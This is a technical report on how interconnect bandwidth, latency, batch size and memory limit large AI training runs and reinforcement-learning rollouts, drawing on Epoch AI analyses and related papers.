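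Larger runs need more updates. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that developers follow the Chinchilla rule, a 2022 finding that a given amount of computation produces the best model with about 20 training tokens per parameter. Training a model with N parameters then takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N² FLOP. With 100 times the computation, a developer can train a model with 10 times the parameters on 10 times the tokens. If the batch size stays the same, the run needs 10 times as many updates, each with 10 times as much arithmetic. To finish in the same three months, the developer needs 100 times as many chips, so each chip does a tenth as much work per update.

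The fixed run time is a reasonable assumption. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a summary of the analysis, explains that runs rarely last more than six months because the hardware and software would be out of date by the end of a longer run.

### Critical batch size

Developers can train with fewer updates by using larger batches, but only up to a point. The gradient from a batch is a noisy estimate of how the weights should change. While the noise is large, doubling the batch allows steps about twice as big, which halves the number of updates needed. Once the estimate is precise, extra tokens hardly improve it. The critical batch size is roughly the size at which the benefit of larger batches starts to diminish.

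Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation that Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

**improvement per update = largest possible improvement ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)**

If the critical batch size stays constant during a run, this formula determines how many updates and tokens the run needs to reach a given quality:

| Batch size, relative to critical | Updates, relative to the minimum | Tokens, relative to the minimum |
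|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

Raising the batch size from its critical value to ten times that value cuts the number of updates by 45%, but takes 5.5 times as many tokens and therefore 5.5 times as much arithmetic.

The critical batch size grows as a model improves, because the model's remaining errors become smaller and take more examples to detect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this argument and the Chinchilla results to derive a batch size that grows with the sixth root of training computation, so a run with a million times the computation can use a batch ten times as large. They start from 4.2 million tokens for a run of 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

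They also need to know how many layers larger models will have. In the models from the Chinchilla study, the number of layers grew with the number of parameters to the power of 0.27, while batch size grows with the power of 0.33. These effects roughly cancel out because the limits depend on batch size divided by the number of layers. The simple versions of their formulas therefore use a batch size of 4 million tokens and 100 layers for runs of every size.

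### When bandwidth starts to lower utilization

As chips get smaller pieces of each matrix multiplication, they do less arithmetic for every byte they move. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate the smallest piece that keeps a server with eight H100s busy. It is a square block of weights 26,400 numbers wide, multiplied by the minimum of 591 tokens given earlier. With a narrower block, the server would wait for partial results from the network.

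Once every server has a piece of this size, adding more servers lowers utilization. With 4 million tokens and 100 layers, a cluster reaches this point at about 300,000 servers, or 2.5 million H100s. In three months at peak speed, it does 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, enough to train a model with 13 trillion parameters.

A more detailed simulation gave the same result. For each size of run, it searched the possible ways of splitting the work, assuming clock speeds the chips can sustain. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph set the limit at the point where utilization drops below 80% of what a single GPU achieves.

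| Chip | Ordinary models | Models with experts |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| A100 | 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| H100 | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

The H100 has more than three times the A100's peak speed, but its largest efficient training run is smaller. Epoch AI attributes this to memory and interconnect bandwidth, which grew less than arithmetic speed. A faster chip can therefore lower the limit on efficient training runs, although any run below that limit still needs fewer chips.

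Developers can exceed this limit if they are willing to pay for more chips per unit of work. Utilization then falls roughly as the inverse cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips do about five times as much work.

### The latency limit

Latency sets a limit that more chips can't overcome. A layer in this analysis has two weight matrices, so the forward pass needs two multiplications per layer, in sequence. The backward pass needs four, but two of them calculate weight gradients, which the calculations for other layers don't depend on. Each update therefore needs at least four sequential multiplications per layer.

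Each of these takes some minimum time, however many chips share it. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 9 microseconds. Half of that is the 4.5 microseconds they measured for a tiny multiplication on an A100, and the other half allows for communication between chips. With four of these per layer and 100 layers, an update takes at least 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds, or 3.6 milliseconds.

Three months are about 7.9 million seconds, which leaves time for 2.2 billion updates. At 4 million tokens each, the run gets through 8.8 quadrillion tokens, the right amount for a model with 440 trillion parameters. The general formula for an ordinary model is

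**largest run = 3/320 × (batch size ÷ layers × run time ÷ latency)²**

The expression in brackets is 4 × 10⁶ ÷ 100 × 7.9 × 10⁶ ÷ (9 × 10⁻⁶), or 3.5 × 10¹⁶. Squaring it and multiplying by 3/320 gives 1.16 × 10³¹ multiply-accumulates. Each multiply-accumulate is two FLOP, so the largest possible run is 2.3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Latency is a minor problem today. Under the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP has about 0.55 seconds for each update, 150 times the minimum.

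Even with unlimited bandwidth, utilization would start to fall well before the absolute limit. A developer has to send about 200 microbatches through a 100-stage pipeline to keep it busy. Each chip then does 1,200 multiplications in a row per update, three times the 400 in the shortest possible sequence. Keeping the pipeline busy therefore reduces the largest model to a third of its size at the absolute limit, and the largest run to a ninth, or about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP.

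These figures are rough because the formula squares everything inside the brackets, so a six-month run would have four times the limit. Nine microseconds may also be too low, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that combining results among eight GPUs over NVLink typically takes about 10 microseconds alone. With 14.5 microseconds in total, the limit would be about 9 × 10³⁰ FLOP. They describe their estimate as accurate to within one or two orders of magnitude.

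Training data could run out at a similar scale. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, which lists this "latency wall" as a possible limit on AI progress, estimates that 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens will be available for training by 2030. The example's 8.8 quadrillion tokens are within that range, at a little under half the upper figure.

### What would raise the limits

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph repeated the simulation with better hardware. The next table shows how large a run can get on H100s before utilization drops below their 80% threshold.

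| Change | Ordinary models | Models with experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| A tenth of the latency | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ FLOP | 1 × 10³² FLOP |
| Infinitely fast network, a tenth of the latency | 9 × 10³¹ FLOP | 6 × 10³² FLOP |

For ordinary models, lower latency raises the limit 5-fold and faster links raise it 20-fold, but the two together raise it 2,500-fold. With only one improvement, runs soon reach the limit that the other would have removed. The combined result is above the 2 × 10³¹ FLOP calculated earlier because cutting latency to a tenth raises the absolute limit 100-fold. It also doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that better interconnects might extend efficient training by two orders of magnitude at most.

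A tenfold cut in latency would be hard to achieve, because communication between chips would then take only several times as long as a chip's access to its own memory. Epoch AI reports that latency has improved more slowly than any other important hardware measure since the V100.

Larger batches would help far more and require no new hardware. If the batch size grew with the cube root of computation instead of the sixth root, utilization on H100s would stay high up to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. A run of that size would be unaffordable anyway, since Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that even 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices.

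### What the analysis leaves out

Most of the omissions make the limits too high. The simulated chips never fail, and every expert gets the same number of tokens. The simulation also ignores attention and the small steps between matrix multiplications, and assumes that most communication overlaps with computation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore expect real runs to do somewhat worse. Fernandez and colleagues found that real clusters already lose utilization at a much smaller scale, 2,048 GPUs, but their models and batches were also far smaller than those in this analysis.

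The latency limit also depends on the 20-token rule. For a given amount of computation, using more tokens per parameter means training a smaller model with more updates, which lowers the limit in proportion. Llama 3.1 405B's training computation implies about 39 tokens per parameter, which would halve the limit. Developers could raise the limit by using fewer than 20, but Epoch AI considers this implausible because the model would be worse for the same computation.

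A different training method could change the results completely. Second-order optimizers, which also measure how quickly the gradient changes, might work with much larger batches, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider it unclear whether these optimizers will ever be practical for the largest models.

### Newer evidence on batch size

When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote their paper, little research existed on how the critical batch size grows. They took the cube-root law from DeepSeek's 2024 paper on its first language models. A few days before they published, Zhang and colleagues released a study in which the critical batch size grew as the number of training tokens to the power of 0.47, or, under the Chinchilla rule, as computation to the power of about 0.24. Epoch AI also put this law into the simulation.

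| Batch-size law | Batch growth for 10 times the computation | Utilization falls from |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's baseline | 1.5× | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1.7× | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |
| DeepSeek | 2.1× | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |

Small differences in growth have a large effect because they compound over many orders of magnitude. At 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the baseline gives a batch of 27 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues' law gives 105 million with the constant Epoch AI used, and 136 million with the one later papers cite.

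DeepSeek's law is the weakest basis for a forecast. It describes the batch size that gives the best model for a given amount of computation. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) treats this batch size as separate from the critical batch size. DeepSeek also trained many of its models on more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends.

Later studies support the middle row better. *Power Lines* (2025) also found that the critical batch size follows a power law in the number of training tokens. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the critical batch size grows with computation mostly because larger runs use more tokens, not because the models are larger.

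*Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) provides a rough check on Zhang and colleagues' law, which predicts a critical batch size of about 1.2 million tokens for a run on 10.4 billion tokens. The paper reports runs of that length with batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. The loss, a measure of prediction error, differed by no more than 0.004, so all of these batches were below the critical size and the law's prediction was, if anything, too low.

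*Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured how the critical batch size changes during training. It followed a similar pattern in OLMo language models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, starting near zero, rising quickly and then levelling off. The researchers then trained the smaller model with batches that started small and grew as the critical size did, and reached a slightly better loss with 43% fewer updates. Fewer updates help with latency because each one can take longer in a run of the same length. But the levelling off is hard to reconcile with the idea that the critical size keeps growing as a model improves.

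These experiments are all far smaller than the runs in question. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used Zhang and colleagues' law for runs of up to 152 billion tokens, and kept its batches at least 20% below the predicted critical size to be safe. A run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would have 1,700 times as many tokens. The evidence suggests the baseline is too pessimistic, but extrapolating that far could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

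### Larger groups of fast links

The H100 servers that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider each have eight GPUs connected by NVLink, while a Rubin rack has 72. Substituting the rack for the server in their bandwidth formula shows how much this matters. The rack does 36 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per second as the server and has 40 times the network bandwidth and 52 times the memory bandwidth. The smallest efficient piece of work is therefore slightly smaller for the rack, at 23,700 weights wide and 417 tokens, but the rack finishes it much faster.

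A cluster of these racks can train a larger model in three months, and a larger model has more weights to divide among more racks. The limit therefore grows with the square of the speed per rack. It is about 8 × 10³¹ FLOP, 4,000 times the limit for H100 servers. This figure assumes that NVLink never slows the chips down inside the rack. Applying the formula to single GPUs connected by NVLink gives a smaller limit of 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

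Both results are above the 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP at which latency starts to lower utilization, so latency would limit training first. But the simple formulas probably overestimate the limit. For H100s with NVLink speed between all chips, they give about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, while the full simulation gave only 4 × 10²⁹. A cautious estimate for Rubin racks is therefore a few times 10²⁹ FLOP, still more than ten times the H100 limit.

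### Synchronizing less often

Epoch AI adds that the latency limit holds only if developers keep gradient descent's rule that every update builds on the one before. Low-communication training relaxes this rule. Each site keeps its own copy of the model and makes hundreds of updates on its own share of the data before combining its changes with those of the other sites. Google DeepMind published a method of this kind, DiLoCo, in 2023. With eight groups of chips that synchronized every 500 updates, it matched the quality of ordinary training, though only on models with up to 400 million parameters.

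Synchronizing less often greatly reduces the bandwidth needed between sites. Suppose two sites share a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP with a total batch of 4 million tokens. The model's 13 trillion weights take up 26 TB as 16-bit numbers, and an update takes about 0.12 seconds. Each site would have to receive more than 200 TB/s if they exchanged gradients after every update, but only about 0.4 TB/s if they synchronized every 500 updates.

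The effect on latency is less certain. Each site must still process its layers and updates in order, so the minimum time per update stays the same. But if eight sites each make updates with the full critical batch size, together they process eight times as many tokens in three months. If the combined model learned as much from those tokens as it would in ordinary training, the latency limit would rise 64-fold, to about 1.5 × 10³³ FLOP. In practice, the sites' copies of the model diverge between synchronizations, and some of the training progress is lost when they are combined. The main uncertainty is how much is lost at this scale.

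### How many years of growth are left

The computation used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. For the largest language models, Epoch AI puts growth at about 5-fold a year since 2020. Growth could slow to 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the total computing power of newly sold AI chips has grown since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The table starts from GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026.

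| Limit | Size of run | Years at 5× | Years at 4.3× | Years at 2.5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilization falls on H100 servers | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Utilization falls with NVLink speed everywhere | 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| Latency lowers utilization, unlimited bandwidth | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP | 5.0 | 5.5 | 8.8 |
| Latency makes larger runs impossible | 2 × 10³¹ FLOP | 6.2 | 6.8 | 10.9 |

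The first row is mostly of historical interest, because developers are unlikely to use H100s for a run of that size in 2028. The second row is a better guide for newer chips. By its figures, the first serious loss of utilization would come around 2030 or 2031 if training keeps growing at its recent pace.

The starting point is uncertain. Our World in Data notes that about half of the notable models, including many of the newest leading ones, have no estimate of training computation, so a larger run may already have taken place. Its *Notable AI models* says that even the best estimates in the database can be off by a factor of three. If GPT-6 Astra took three times as much computation as estimated, each figure in the 4.3× column would fall by about nine months. On the other hand, the database counts all of a model's training, including the later stages, while Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's analysis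 covers only the main run on text.

Some leading developers are much further from the limits. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes a statement that Anthropic published with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to the statement, most of the company's 2026 models took no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, although a reply to the post points out that the largest ones may have taken more. Starting from 10²⁶ FLOP and growing 4.3-fold a year, training runs would take 3.6 years to reach even the H100 limit.

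Growth may also slow. Epoch AI finds that longer runs have accounted for about a third of the increase in training computation since 2018, but runs can't keep getting longer if they have to end within a few months. Without that contribution, 5-fold growth would become about 3-fold. Epoch AI suggests that developers could compensate by using more chips or spreading runs over more clusters, which would make data movement a bigger problem.

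A single data center will soon have enough chips to reach the first limit. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have the capacity for more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run, that is 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months.

Power and money are likely to stop developers before latency does. A three-month run of 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP would take about 95 million Rubin GPUs running at their 16-bit peak. At 2,500 watts each, they would need almost 240 gigawatts, while the largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of has a capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. With 8-bit numbers, the run would still need more than 50 gigawatts.

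## Why is reinforcement learning more exposed to the gap?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to problems and then trains on them. It writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip reads the model's weights from memory but does very little arithmetic with them. When the answers are long, writing them takes up most of the training time. Limited memory bandwidth can therefore slow reinforcement learning much more than pretraining, the main training run on existing text.

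### How a step works

Developers use reinforcement learning after pretraining, often on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math and coding tasks. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason at length this way. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) divides each step into three phases:

1. In the rollout, the model generates answers to a sample of problems. For a model with 32 billion parameters, a step typically covers about 8,000 answers.
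2. A program or another model scores the answers. This takes very little time, because even a scoring model only needs a forward pass over each answer.
3. In the learning phase, the chips run a backward pass on the answers and adjust the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The updated model then writes the answers for the next step. Developers prepare the text for pretraining once, but in reinforcement learning the model has to keep generating new answers because it changes with every update, as *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains.

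### How much time generation takes

The share of time spent generating answers depends mostly on their length. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) gives figures for two models, each trained first with short answers and then with long ones. *EfficientRollout* (2026) covers the first 20 steps of training a 7-billion-parameter model, and *History Rhymes* (2025) compares limits on answer length.

| Source | Model | Answers | Generation's share of time |
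|---|---|---|---|
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 8 billion parameters | Short | 37% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 30 billion, with experts | Short | 23% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 8 billion parameters | Long | 81% |
| *CantoneseLLM v2* | 30 billion, with experts | Long | 87% |
| *EfficientRollout* | Qwen2.5-7B | – | 58–71% |
| *History Rhymes* | Math model | Up to 16,000 tokens | 91% |
| *History Rhymes* | Code model | Up to 16,000 tokens | 84% |
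| *History Rhymes* | Both | Up to 32,000 tokens or more | Over 95% |

*Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found a share of at least 50% even for a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning can also take a large amount of compute in total. For *CantoneseLLM v2*, it took 1,697 GPU-hours, about five times as many as the project's other training stages combined. That comparison excludes the original pretraining, because the project started from existing models.

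In reinforcement learning, generation's share of the arithmetic is much smaller than its share of the time. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and learning from it takes about 6, so generation accounts for a quarter of the FLOP if the developer trains on every token. If generation takes 70% of the time and learning takes the rest, the chips run one-seventh as fast during generation as during learning. If generation takes 91% of the time, they run one-thirtieth as fast. With 40% utilization during learning, utilization over the whole step is 16% in the first case and about 5% in the second.

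Faster arithmetic therefore speeds up reinforcement learning less than it does pretraining. Suppose a step spends 70 seconds on generation, limited only by memory bandwidth, and 30 seconds on learning, limited only by compute. Doubling peak FLOP/s shortens the step from 100 seconds to 85, while doubling memory bandwidth shortens it to 65.

### One FLOP per byte

A chip processes a prompt all at once, in a phase called prefill. This consists of large matrix multiplications and is usually compute-bound. Decoding, the generation of new tokens, has to go one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. With a single answer, the chip multiplies one token's numbers by every weight matrix. Each 16-bit weight takes up 2 bytes and needs one multiply-add, or 2 FLOP, so the arithmetic intensity is

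**2 FLOP ÷ 2 bytes = 1 FLOP per byte**

The H100's machine balance is 295 operations per byte, but generating one answer at a time uses only about one operation per byte, so the chip reaches at most 0.3% of its peak. For each token, Llama 3 8B needs all 16 GB of its weights, which an H100 reads in 4.8 milliseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.016 milliseconds. The chip can therefore generate at most about 210 tokens per second, and an answer of 16,000 tokens takes at least 76 seconds.

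Gholami and colleagues measured the effect with two models with almost the same design and FLOP count. BERT-Base processes all the tokens of a text together, while GPT-2 generates them one by one. On an Intel server processor, GPT-2 took much longer at every text length and was even slower than BERT-Large, which does more arithmetic. By their count, GPT-2 moved orders of magnitude more data, so its arithmetic intensity was lower by a similar factor. They tested one text at a time and note that large batches behave differently, which matters here because reinforcement learning can use very large batches.

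### Batching and the key-value cache

If a chip generates several answers at once, it can read each weight once and use it for all of them. With B answers, the intensity of the weight matrices is about B FLOP per byte, so an H100 needs roughly 300 answers to keep its arithmetic units busy. A step with 8,000 answers is well above that, but each chip may get fewer than 300 if the step is divided among many chips.

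Larger batches make each answer slower, which a user would notice. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports NVIDIA's Rubin system's results on MLPerf, an industry benchmark. Going from 5 to 1,536 simultaneous requests raised total output 61-fold, from 804 to about 48,900 tokens per second, but cut the speed of each request by 80%. In reinforcement learning, nobody waits for individual answers, so developers can choose the larger batch.

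They are limited by stored context. In attention, every new token needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. Recalculating them each time would be wasteful, so the chip keeps them in memory, in the key-value cache. Patel and Singh give its size:

**cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number**

The 2 stands for keys and values, and a head is one of several attention calculations that a layer runs in parallel. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, so at 16 bits per number, each token adds 131 KB to the cache. At 131,072 tokens, the cache for a single answer is 17.2 GB, which is larger than the model's weights.

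Every answer has its own cache, so a larger batch doesn't raise the intensity of attention. In Llama 3 8B, four heads share each set of keys and values, so each 2-byte number takes part in four multiply-adds, which gives 4 FLOP per byte. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies the repeated loading of both weights and caches as the main limit on generation speed in reinforcement learning.

The caches also take memory, which limits the batch size. An H100 has 80 GB, and Llama 3 8B's weights take 16 GB, leaving 64 GB for caches. The table shows how many answers fit and how fast the chip can generate them if memory bandwidth is the only limit.

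| Length of every answer | Cache per answer | Answers that fit | Tokens per second | Share of peak FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.54 GB | 119 | 5,000 | 9% |
| 16,384 tokens | 2.1 GB | 29 | 1,240 | 3% |
| 32,768 tokens | 4.3 GB | 14 | 620 | 2% |
| 131,072 tokens | 17.2 GB | 3 | 150 | 1% |

The chip never gets close to 300 answers, and answers eight times as long are generated at an eighth of the speed. Answers start short and grow, so the average speed over a rollout is higher than the row for its final length shows. But real systems don't reach full bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) fitted a similar calculation to 111 measured runs of the language model Kimi K2.5. The best fit had only 30% of the rated memory bandwidth, though this figure also reflects time spent sending data between GPUs.

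When many users send long prompts, operators can use idle arithmetic units to process new prompts during decoding. Epoch AI calculates that, with 8,000-token prompts and 1,000-token answers, a rack of 72 GPUs becomes compute-bound at about 870 simultaneous requests. Reinforcement learning on math problems has short prompts and long answers, so there is much less prompt processing to occupy the idle units.

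### Waiting for the longest answer

The batch also shrinks during the rollout because short answers finish first. For Llama 3.1 8B, *EfficientRollout* reports that half of the answers in one step were complete within 10 seconds, 90% within 16 and 99% within 30, but the last one took 123 seconds. For the last three-quarters of the rollout, the chips were working on at most 1% of the answers, so their arithmetic intensity was close to that of generating a single answer.

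In the usual, synchronous form of reinforcement learning, the learning phase can't start until the last answer is complete. *History Rhymes* found that the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout. Adding GPUs to spread out the answers doesn't help, because the longest answer still has to be generated one token at a time.

### Trading arithmetic for bandwidth

Since decoding leaves arithmetic units idle, developers can speed it up with methods that do more arithmetic for each byte read from memory. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens. The main model checks them all in one pass, reading its weights once for several tokens, and keeps only those consistent with its own predictions. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) tested this in two reinforcement learning setups in which generation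 took 65–72% of the time. Generation became 1.54 and 1.77 times as fast, and whole steps 1.35 and 1.41 times as fast, with nearly identical accuracy throughout training. The method stops helping once the batch is large enough to make decoding compute-bound.

Model designers have also made the cache smaller. Llama 2 7B stores separate keys and values for every head, and at 131,072 tokens its cache would be 68.7 GB, four times the size of Llama 3 8B's. DeepSeek's models shrink the cache further by compressing the keys and values, which Patel and Singh say reduces it roughly tenfold compared with storing them separately for every head. According to Epoch AI, this method roughly quadruples the arithmetic for attention during decoding, which is worthwhile on a chip limited by memory bandwidth.

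### Inference capacity has grown faster than compute

According to recent estimates, the world's capacity to run models is growing faster than its FLOP/s. This is the opposite of what we would expect if memory limits decoding and memory bandwidth grows more slowly than compute.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Nexithon Technologies describes the index as an estimate of how much of a fixed workload each chip can serve, expressed in units of one GB300, NVIDIA's 2025 GPU. Memory and communication therefore affect a chip's score by changing how much of that workload it can serve. The index focuses on agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps and so build up long contexts.

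The GB300 has 2.5 times the H100's 8-bit FLOP/s but, by this estimate, about 25 times its capacity for agents. Part of the difference comes from the links, since a GPU in a rack of 72 has about 1.9 times the capacity of the same type of GPU in a server of eight. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li (2026) combined the index with chip sales data and found that total capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Capacity per unit of compute therefore rose by 77% in a year.

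Memory bandwidth alone can't explain a 25-fold gain, because the GB300's is only 2.4 times the H100's. Memory capacity probably matters more. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, which fill 500 GB at 4 bits each. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, which leaves 140 GB for caches, while a rack of GB300s has 20.7 TB, which leaves about 20.2 TB. Using Epoch AI's figures for the model's cache, the server has room for about 33 contexts of 128,000 tokens, or 4 per GPU, and the rack has room for about 4,800, or 67 per GPU. The rack can therefore work on many more answers each time it reads the weights.

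Benchmark measurements are consistent with this. Artificial Analysis replays real coding-agent sessions and counts how many agents a system can serve at once without becoming too slow. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports 57.5 agents per GPU on the GB300 and 1.4 on the H200, a 41-fold difference, even though the H200 has more memory and bandwidth than the H100.

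*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) argues that memory capacity is a separate limit, which the roofline model leaves out. When a system's memory is full, it can use little of its compute or its bandwidth. SemiAnalysis adds that long conversations force operators to move caches from HBM to ordinary memory or solid-state drives. In a test that Nexithon Technologies describes, a server with eight B300s produced 3.7 times as many tokens per GPU-hour when it could keep caches on shared drives. Without the drives, 60% of its prefill work repeated earlier calculations. WEKA, which sells such storage, ran the test with the cloud company Nebius.

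If the memory wall means only the ratio of FLOP/s to bandwidth on one chip, it is therefore a poor guide to the growth of memory-bound work. Manufacturers also added memory and connected more GPUs, and these changes had such large effects because memory was the limit. Some of the gain will be hard to repeat, since NVIDIA has kept 72 GPUs per rack for Rubin. The estimate of 4.6-fold growth covers only one year and comes from a model of the workload.

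Reinforcement learning should benefit from much of this, because it also generates long contexts in large batches. It will probably gain less than serving does, since the index doesn't include the learning phase or the wait for the longest answer.

### Chips that keep everything in on-chip memory

Some companies, including Groq and Cerebras, have avoided HBM by keeping the weights next to the arithmetic units in SRAM, the fast memory that processors use for caches. SRAM takes up much more area per bit than DRAM, so a chip can hold far less of it.

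The table compares the H100 with Groq's first chip and Cerebras's WSE-3, a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. The WSE-3's 44 GB of memory and peak of 125,000 TFLOP/s come from youngju.dev (2026), a personal blog, and the other figures come from the manufacturers. The last column shows how many chips it takes to hold a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit weights, not counting any caches.

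| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Machine balance (FLOP per byte) | Chips for 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 295 | 2 |
| Groq, first chip | 0.23 GB | 80 TB/s | 2.4 | 609 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 6 | 4 |

With a balance of 2.4, Groq's chip could reach about 40% of its peak while generating a single answer, compared with 0.3% for the H100. Groq's chip and the wafer-scale design can both generate individual answers very quickly, which would suit the end of a rollout, when only a few long answers remain. They are much less suited to large batches with long contexts. A 128,000-token context in Kimi K2.6 takes up about 4.2 GB, so a whole wafer could hold only ten such contexts, with no space left for weights.

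Groq's chip is also the more specialized of the two. *Beyond GPUs* (Walia, 2026) describes it as built only for inference. Training with Adam would need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model would fill 557 of Groq's chips, compared with 70 for its 16-bit weights alone.

Cerebras does offer its chip for training. In 2023 it trained its Cerebras-GPT models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on an earlier version of the chip. For large models, its systems keep the weights in external memory and send them to the chip one layer at a time. But the extra bandwidth helps less in pretraining, where large matrix multiplications already keep ordinary GPUs busy. Patel and Singh still call GPUs the workhorse of training.

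### Arithmetic inside the memory

Processing-in-memory puts small arithmetic units inside the DRAM chips, beside the banks of cells. Together, the banks can read far more data than the wires to the processor can carry, so calculations done beside them have more bandwidth. They also use less energy. Attention during decoding suits this design because it reads the entire key-value cache and does only a few operations on each number.

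The arithmetic units take up space that would otherwise hold data, and DRAM manufacturing processes are poor at making fast logic. A stack of this kind that Samsung presented in 2021 held 6 GB instead of the usual 8 and did 1.2 TFLOP/s, about 1% of the V100's peak. Software also has to place the data each unit needs in that unit's own bank.

Patel and Singh consider processing-in-memory the most promising near-term response to the memory wall, but they see it as an addition to GPUs, which would still do the large matrix multiplications. In reinforcement learning, it could speed up attention during the rollout. It would help little with the learning phase or pretraining, where most of the work needs more arithmetic than such memory can provide.

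## Does memory limit how much AI computing capacity is built?

Since 2025, the supply of high-bandwidth memory has probably been the tightest limit on how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Even so, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter still rises about 2.5-fold a year. A memory shortage limits the number of chips, which is the factor in the formula for training computation that has contributed most to the growth of large training runs.

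### Where the growth of training runs came from

Epoch AI broke down the growth in training computation since 2018 for models that were among the ten largest of their time. The ranges in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the shares are on a logarithmic scale.

| Factor | Growth per year | Range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 40% |
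| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Peak FLOP/s per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |

The three factors multiply to 3.6× a year, a little less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly. The figures differ because each factor is missing data for different models. Among the five largest models of their time, the number of chips accounted for 48% of the growth.

Utilization is missing from the table because Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models. Among those, it rose by about 1.1× a year, with a range from no growth to 1.2×. A widening gap between compute and bandwidth should lower utilization, so developers seem to have compensated with better software and larger batches, though so few models provide only weak evidence of this.

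Together, increases in the number of chips and their speed make computing capacity grow 2.4× a year. This closely matches *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which collected data on more than 500 systems and found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5× a year. Their hardware cost and power needs doubled every year.

For the largest language models alone, Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. If the increase in chips accounts for 40% of that growth too, the number of chips per run rose about 1.9-fold a year. Chips may soon have to contribute more, because on current trends the length of training runs will reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027.

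### The claim of 750-fold growth every two years

Gholami and colleagues put the growth in training computation at 750× every two years (27× a year), far above Epoch AI's 25× every two years (5× a year).

The two rates cover different models and periods. Gholami and colleagues fitted a line to language models and other Transformers (the design behind nearly all current language models) from 2018 to 2022. The early models were small next to the largest AI systems of the time, so developers could scale them up quickly with existing chips. Epoch AI found the same pattern in its own data. Computation for notable language models grew 9.5× a year from 2017 to 2024, but growth among the largest ones slowed to about 5× a year around mid-2020, when they caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds.

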